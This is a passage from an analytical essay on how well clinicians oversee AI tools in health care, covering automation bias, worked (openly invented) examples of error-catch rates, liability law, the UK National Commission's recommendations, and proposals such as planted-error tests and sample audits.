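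Approval without reading is also harder to detect than silent non-use, which showed up in the Summary Care Record's log. Even before AI, some records overstated what clinicians had done. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters. They could confirm only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the doctors had recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems they had recorded examining. Observers may have missed some of what the doctors did, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a record as proof of a check. These doctors had made the entries themselves, whereas an AI scribe can produce a complete-looking note without the doctor composing any of it.

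Faults in the older systems, such as a frozen screen or a wristband that would not scan, were often obvious, and they pushed staff into workarounds. AI errors are often plausible. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out that clinicians are expected to detect omissions and changes of emphasis that may not be apparent from the text. Other faults are invisible in any single case, so a doctor reviewing one X-ray at a time could hardly discover them. Price describes software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings.

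### A calculation of how many errors review stops

Because an error has to get through four steps before a clinician stops it, the overall rate is a product:

Share of errors stopped = P(seen) × P(evaluated given seen) × P(recognised given evaluated) × P(acted on given recognised)

No study has measured all four probabilities for one AI tool in use, so the values here are invented. Suppose clinicians see 900 of 1,000 wrong outputs (90%), evaluate 540 of those (60%), recognise the error in 270 of those (50%), and act on 243 of those (90%). Review then stops 24% of errors, although no single step fails more than half the time.

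Improving the stronger steps helps little. If clinicians acted on every error they recognised, the total would rise only to 27%.

Real clinicians do not work at a constant rate. Suppose half of the wrong outputs arrive on quiet shifts and half on busy ones, and that clinicians on busy shifts evaluate fewer outputs and do it less well.

| | Seen | Evaluated | Recognised | Acted on | Errors stopped |
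|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shift the same | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 24% |
| Quiet shift | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 58% |
| Busy shift | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5% |

The average of the quiet and busy shifts is 32%, which is higher than 24% even though evaluation still averages 0.6 and recognition 0.5 across the two kinds of shift. It is higher because most evaluation now happens on quiet shifts, when clinicians are also better at recognising errors. They recognise the error in 65% of the outputs they evaluate, rather than 50%.

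Clinicians catch 32% of wrong outputs overall, but patients on quiet shifts have fairly good protection and those on busy shifts have almost none. A manager who saw only the overall figure might wrongly conclude that review gives every patient modest protection. Of 1,000 wrong outputs, 684 get past the clinicians, 476 of them on busy shifts. A second colleague may also be least likely to catch the mistake on a busy shift.

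The average also depends on when the errors occur. If 70% of the wrong outputs arrived on busy shifts, because those shifts have more patients, review would stop only 21% of errors, even though clinicians on each kind of shift worked as before. A hospital that tested its review process only on quiet shifts would measure 58% and could greatly overestimate how many errors review stops overall.

The direction of the split is plausible, given the Dutch workload figures and the fall in use over a shift at Rambam, but its size is a guess. The same reasoning applies to differences between hospitals. Price argues that care is most rushed where funding is lowest, so a national average could hide hospitals where review stops very little.

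### When rejecting a tool is oversight

Rejecting a bad tool can itself be oversight, although the argument laid out in premises treats bypassing as a failure. UC Davis, for example, eventually dropped the chest sensor that its nurses had questioned. The EU's AI Act includes rejection among the things an overseer must be able to do. Lawton and colleagues describe the "off" switch as the greatest threat to the adoption of AI in health care, but they also want clinicians to feel confident rejecting outputs they believe are wrong.

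Refusing a whole tool stops all of its errors but also loses its correct results. In the Swedish ECG results, ignoring every report of atrial flutter would have removed 27 errors and lost 53 correct reports, while ignoring every report of atrial fibrillation would have removed 62 errors and lost 846 correct ones. A doctor could reasonably decide to distrust the flutter reports and keep using the others, but would need to know how often each kind was wrong.

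Refusal therefore counts as oversight when it is based on some evaluation of the tool's outputs, as when a ward tries an alert for a month, follows up the patients and finds the alert useless. A doctor who never opens the tool is not overseeing it, even if the tool later turns out to be bad. A refusal based on evaluation can still be wrong, as the experiments and the kidney alerts showed.

With advisory AI, even a silent refusal protects the clinician's own patients from bad advice, as long as ordinary care is still in place. It does little for other clinicians' patients, because colleagues keep receiving the same advice and managers see low usage without learning the reason. Silent refusal may be the usual pattern, since Castro (2026) observes in *AI adoption in health care stalls on trust, not resistance* that clinicians rarely refuse a new tool out loud.

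Clinicians find it harder to refuse advice when a hospital builds a protocol around it, as Adam Hart found with the sepsis alert in Nevada. According to Scientific American, nurses also saw Epic's sepsis algorithm become policy despite its flaws. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model.

Clinicians may also feel less free to reject advice than they expect. Lawton and colleagues cite a survey of 929 doctors in which 54% felt confident about ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. In the simulated consultations, however, disagreeing with the tool unsettled several clinicians. One said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot", and another felt some pressure to start a patient on insulin. The clinicians expected to be liable whether or not they followed the tool. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted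 clinical documentation* that a reviewer needs the authority to get a problem acted on, as well as information and time. Their evidence comes from online discussions, some of which described staff who lacked the final say but could still protect patients by raising a concern with someone senior.

When AI acts by default, a clinician has to take action to reject its output. Deleting a drafted message and writing a new one stops every error in the draft, and it can be quick. In the study of message drafts, clinicians who kept less than a tenth of the draft took a median of 171 seconds in total, compared with 153 for those who kept more. But a doctor who decides that a scribe is unreliable, stops reading its notes and keeps signing them has not rejected anything, and every error enters the record under the doctor's name.

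## Proposals for making clinician review work or relying on it less

In 2026 several journal articles argued that clinicians can't do all the checking that health systems expect of them. Some authors want employers to give clinicians the time and authority to check properly, while others want health systems to depend less on these checks.

### The 2026 critiques

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly that clinician oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who can't see how many of the tools work. Health systems borrowed the approach from engineering because it promised safety without slowing the introduction of AI. It rests on what Toro-Tobon and colleagues call "a fragile assumption", that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch a complex system's errors. The experiments support their doubts about reliability. Doctors in Biro and colleagues'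 simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty messages, even though they had no patients waiting.

In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues give three reasons why clinician review fails. AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. A single reviewer can't detect harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. And clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the AI's output.

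More time for review would not help clinicians notice that a tool makes more errors in some groups of patients. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers in most patients but 30% in older women from one ethnic minority. A radiologist who sees five cancers a year in these women would expect the tool to miss one or two instead of none or one, and could not tell whether the extra miss was bad luck.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the institutions that design and deploy the tools. The first idea resembles the version of GPT-4 that Everett and colleagues built to compare its analysis with the doctor's. Using this version brought doctors' scores close to the AI's but not above them. A community body could act on patterns that no reviewer sees, but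 only if the hospital gave it error rates for each patient group.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen are more hopeful about making clinician review work. Their commentary in npj Digital Medicine sets four conditions for it, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Clinicians need to understand the system, have enough time to evaluate its output, be allowed to challenge it, and be able to step in when it is wrong. Hospitals should plan for all four from the time they buy a system until they retire it.

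These conditions are probably necessary but may not be enough. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of training and were free to reject the AI's advice, yet they scored lower when it contained errors. The conditions also don't give clinicians a reason to look at an output that is nearly always right.

A fourth article, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), discusses trials in which AI alone outscored doctors who had access to it. These results contradict what the article calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. The article suggests studying whether to retrain clinicians, redirect them to other work or replace them in some tasks. It also calls for studies in working clinics, because many trial participants had never used advanced generative AI and the tests covered only a small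 part of medical practice.

The Regulatory Review reports that the law professor W. Nicholson Price also wants policymakers to reduce the clinician's role in oversight. Michigan Law, where he teaches, describes his view as being that clinicians are "often unavailable, ineffective, or both". Price divides AI governance into three levels. National bodies can test a product, hospitals can check that it works on their own patients, and clinicians can judge whether it suits the individual patient. He argues that clinicians currently have too much of this work, and that performance standards should allow for differences among clinicians and their circumstances. A regulator following this advice might approve a tool based on the results that hurried staff get with it, instead of assuming that an attentive expert will use it.

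Much of the disagreement is about why clinician review fails. If clinicians lack time and authority, their employers can provide both, but this will help less if clinicians who have them still can't tell good AI advice from bad. The case for relying on something other than clinician review would then be stronger.

### How liability affects clinicians' decisions

A clinician who disagrees with an AI tool can face blame for either choice.

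| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Patient gets appropriate care | Possible negligence claim for rejecting good advice |
| AI was wrong | Possible negligence claim for accepting bad advice | Patient gets appropriate care, but the clinician may have to justify the override |

In the thyroid case, a patient who has an unnecessary biopsy is probably much less likely to sue than one whose cancer goes undiagnosed, so the endocrinologist has a legal reason to accept the flag even when it looks wrong. If the tool had cleared a suspicious-looking nodule, the endocrinologist would have the same reason to override it and order the biopsy. Fear of liability may therefore lead to more tests whatever the AI recommends, without necessarily improving clinicians' judgement.

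Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes two hypothetical claims. In one, a GP follows an AI tool's advice to raise a patient's warfarin dose after a stomach illness, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the other, AI finds nothing on a chest X-ray, and the reassured radiologist misses a lung cancer. Medical Protection fears that under current UK law the doctor could be wholly liable in both cases, and wants developers to share the liability. It defends doctors against such claims, so its members would benefit directly from the change.

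NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, however, thinks claims are far more likely to be brought against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the developer. Its schemes cover staff who use AI in NHS care, so an NHS doctor would rarely pay damages personally. But Lawton and colleagues found that clinicians worried about their licences as well as their patients, and indemnity schemes don't protect licences.

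The schemes also cover unapproved tools when staff use them to treat NHS patients as part of their jobs, but they do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. Doctors who know this have less reason to hide a scribe's mistake than one might expect from the 2025 warning about individual liability.

NHS Resolution advises clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. In a dispute, a court might ask whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, followed the training and guidance, or ignored the AI's known limitations. The main test in English negligence law is whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way, and whether their view withstands logical scrutiny. No case has yet settled how this test applies to AI. If most doctors come to sign AI notes without reading them, a defendant could argue that this is normal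 practice, though a judge might well find the practice illogical.

The Shared CAIRE project, which produced Lawton and colleagues' simulated consultations, tested six ways of using AI. These ranged from a tool that only presented information to one that dealt with the patient outside the consultation, with a clinician later approving or vetoing its decisions. The team then asked other clinicians to judge from the transcripts, much as expert witnesses would, whether the decisions were appropriate. Both the clinicians in the consultations and the actors playing patients expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues call such a clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a machine part.

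The project recommends that AI give clinicians information instead of recommendations, at least until the law changes. A doctor who receives only information has no recommendation to override. But information can also influence decisions. The trainee radiologists who saw a wrong estimate of a patient's risk sometimes classified the image correctly and still chose the wrong management.

Product liability law could move some of the burden to developers. Under strict liability, a patient has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers mainly physical goods, and Medical Protection argues that it doesn't cover software. NHS Resolution says that a manufacturer may be liable when an AI system malfunctions, and it advises NHS bodies to make sure their contracts let them recover money. But some suppliers' contracts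 limit or exclude the supplier's responsibility, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product, bans contract terms that exclude liability, and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 but not in the rest of the UK, so patients in Northern Ireland could have claims against developers that other UK patients would not have.

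Medical Protection argues that a similar law across the UK would encourage safer design and make doctors more willing to use AI. Both effects are plausible, but neither would necessarily make doctors check its output more carefully. A developer facing a claim would also have a strong reason to argue that the clinician should have caught the error.

### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. A hospital doctor and a GP led the commission, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. In a foreword to *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), the two doctors report that patients and the public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight.

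HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the commission's main proposal on responsibility, a model in which manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. When a hospital buys a tool, the contract should state which risks each side will control, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also wants patients to have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

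Health departments would develop an "AI readiness toolbox" to help hospitals introduce and run particular products. Hospitals could use it to assess their own governance and risk controls, and would share what they learned. Its effect on clinician oversight will depend on the questions it includes. A hospital could report that it has a review policy without changing anything on the wards, but it would find it much harder to report what share of errors its staff catch.

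MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) explains that the recommendations could strengthen professionals' training, give them better evidence about AI tools and support their judgement. The Commission also recommends that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, during design and testing. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in English health care, welcomes this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). It has recently begun an investigation into ambient scribes in hospitals.

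The commission also wants more regular reports on how devices perform in use, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices. People who gave evidence described underreporting and low awareness of the scheme, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Better reporting would help with errors that people notice, but Price (2026) observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, and that poor performance for particular groups usually falls outside the reporting rules.

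Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection was pleased the commission recognised the danger of clinicians becoming liability sinks, but disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that law separately.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations (UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026)). Most do not yet have a timetable, but Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that a full plan is due by spring 2027. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers update their devices, but not on how clinicians review the outputs. It is also starting a new round of its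 AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory methods, to study how to monitor devices after hospitals begin using them (Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026)).

### Review time, fewer alerts and staff involvement

Hospitals can change how their staff review AI without waiting for new rules, but the evidence for most of the practical measures comes from studies of other topics.

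The simplest measure is to schedule time for checking and count it as clinical work. Dutch nurses skipped barcode steps far more often when they had more patients, and AHRQ warns that automation bias is worse under time pressure. But time alone doesn't make people good at finding errors. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case and still didn't outscore the AI.

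Reading twenty 400-word notes a day at 240 words a minute would take a doctor about 33 minutes. NHS England thinks scribes could save two or three minutes per consultation, or 40 to 60 minutes across 20 patients. Unless that estimate already allows for reading, proper review would use up more than half the saving. If time were protected for review, managers would be tempted to fill it with extra appointments, and doctors could spend it on other overdue work.

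Reducing the number of alerts takes less staff time but means missing some patients. In an invented example, a ward gets 100 alerts a week, ten of them correct, and staff act on two of the ten. The hospital raises the threshold, leaving 30 alerts, eight of them correct. For the change to help more patients, staff must now act on more than a quarter of the correct alerts, up from a fifth. That seems achievable, but staff who have learned to dismiss an alert by its title may keep doing so. A hospital may also worry about defending its decision to silence a warning if one of the two missed patients dies.

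Many reformers want clinicians to help design the tools. Clinicians responded better to TREWS than to Epic's sepsis alert, which gives this proposal some support, though the tools differed in more than clinician involvement. Involvement takes experienced staff away from patients, and NHS trusts struggled to release people for it during the national programme. Employers can also reduce it to a formality. The programme listed 400 participants, but nobody could trace a requirement to any of them, so a hospital should record what each suggestion changed.

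Good design mainly addresses non-use and workarounds. It could make staff more likely to approve a tool's output without reading it, because they may trust the tool more if they or colleagues they respect helped to build it.

### Testing and monitoring the reviewers

A hospital could plant errors in drafts to measure how often its staff catch them. The software would insert a known error into an occasional draft, record whether the clinician corrected it, and remove it if they didn't. The hospital would then know what share of the planted errors clinicians caught, which it can't learn from a log of edits. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine.

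If one draft in 100 contained a planted error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get about one test a week. After 20 tests, a doctor who had caught ten errors might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 30% and 70%, a range too wide for ranking individual doctors. If a department caught half the errors in 400 tests, the range would narrow to about 45% to 55%.

Planted errors might also keep people alert, since AHRQ warns that attention falls when a system rarely fails. This effect may be limited, because more than a fifth of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study were faulty and the doctors still missed most of the errors. The main danger is that the software fails to remove a planted error that a doctor has missed, and the hospital itself has then put a false statement in a patient's record. Staff might also warn each other about the tests, or learn to look only for the kinds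 of error the hospital plants.

Monitoring how clinicians review is cheaper, because the software already logs when they open and sign a note. A manager could look for long notes that doctors signed within seconds. Doctors who knew this could leave a note open while they made a phone call, or change one word to register an edit. GPs responded to a target in much the same way when they entered the code for offering a choice of hospital and collected the payment. Monitoring can also discourage careful work if it penalises slowness, as Kaiser's advice nurses complained. It would be safer to use the logs to find clinics where nobody has time to read the notes.

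Auditing a random sample is harder to game. Accurx, which sells an AI scribe to the NHS, told Healthcare Management that it reviews a sample of notes every month for accuracy and safety. To judge the clinicians as well as the software, an auditor would also need the original drafts and recordings, so a hospital would have to decide in advance which to keep.

### Second checks and later audits

A second clinician could also check the output independently. In the Swedish ECG study, all nine patients whose doctors consulted a cardiologist got the right diagnosis. But the cardiologists had more expertise than the primary care doctors, who chose which cases to send.

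An equally busy colleague would add less. In the earlier invented calculation, reviewers stopped 58% of errors on quiet shifts and 5% on busy ones, an average of 32%. A second reviewer with the same abilities would raise these figures to 83% and 9%, and the average to 46%. A hospital that assumed the second reviewer would stop 32% of the remaining errors on every shift would expect an average of 53%. Most of the improvement would go to patients on quiet shifts, who already had better protection.

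Adding a second reader roughly doubles the reviewing time, and staff can avoid the work, as the nurses did when they signed for drugs they hadn't checked. Each reader may also be less careful, expecting the other to catch any mistake. Hospitals could reserve second checks for outputs where an error would be most dangerous, such as a new dose of a high-risk drug, and hide the first reader's verdict from the second.

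The most radical measure is to let the AI act and to audit a sample of the results later. Some hospitals already let software call the rapid response team automatically. Griot and colleagues suggested such sample checks for their hospital assistant.

An audit can find a pattern of errors, but usually too late for the patients in the sample. The sample also has to be large. If auditors find no serious errors in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 in every 10,000. Current scribes may have a higher rate. In the Californian pilot, doctors judged that 5.3% of drafts had errors that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. At that rate, about 530 of every 10,000 unreviewed notes would put such errors into patients' records.

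Managers could bypass an audit by postponing it, since the AI would keep running without it. Clinicians might bypass the new arrangement by checking everything anyway, because they still expected to take the blame. NHS Resolution regards AI as support for clinical judgement and not a substitute for it, "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", so an NHS employer would have to give that authorisation and accept the consequences.

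### Where to keep review and where to replace it

Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. Adam Hart saw his patient's dialysis catheter and refused to give the fluids that the sepsis protocol required. The doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial thought of useful steps that the AI had missed, even though the AI scored higher overall. A patient can also question a clinician and change a decision by explaining what matters to them.

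Public opinion favours keeping clinicians involved. The UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports that the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for AI in health care on certain conditions, including "meaningful human oversight". A clinician who signs a note without reading it doesn't meet that condition. If patients find out, a health system that relies on such signatures may lose more trust than one that openly automates the task.

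The case for replacing review is strongest when clinicians reject more good advice than bad. In the dermatology experiment, when only the doctor or only the AI was right at first, doctors correctly rejected the AI's answer 31 times and wrongly rejected it 61 times. Using the AI's answer every time would have produced 30 more correct decisions. Review would still have been worthwhile if the 31 errors doctors prevented were, on average, at least twice as harmful as the 61 they introduced. The experiment didn't measure harm, and because it used exam-style questions, it couldn't measure what doctors would have learned by examining the patient.

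Agarwal and colleagues propose sending most X-rays either to a radiologist or to the AI alone, which would avoid some of these mistakes. This requires a dependable way to decide which cases the AI can handle, and someone has to keep testing that method as the software and the patients change.

The alternative to AI also varies between countries. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that constant human review is unrealistic and might increase risk. If a clinic can't review every scan, insisting on review could leave patients waiting for a diagnosis that the software could have given at once. A tool that would be a poor substitute for a radiologist in Boston might still be better than a six-month queue elsewhere, provided patients can get treatment for what it finds.

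Automation is easiest to justify when wrong outputs do little harm, staff can reverse them quickly, and someone measures how often they occur. An unnecessary visit from the rapid response team meets the first two conditions, though it takes the team away from other patients. A wrong dose in a signed note may meet none of them. For tasks in between, a hospital could randomly assign some clinics to review every output and others to audit a sample, then compare the number of errors that reach patients and the hours staff spend between the two groups.
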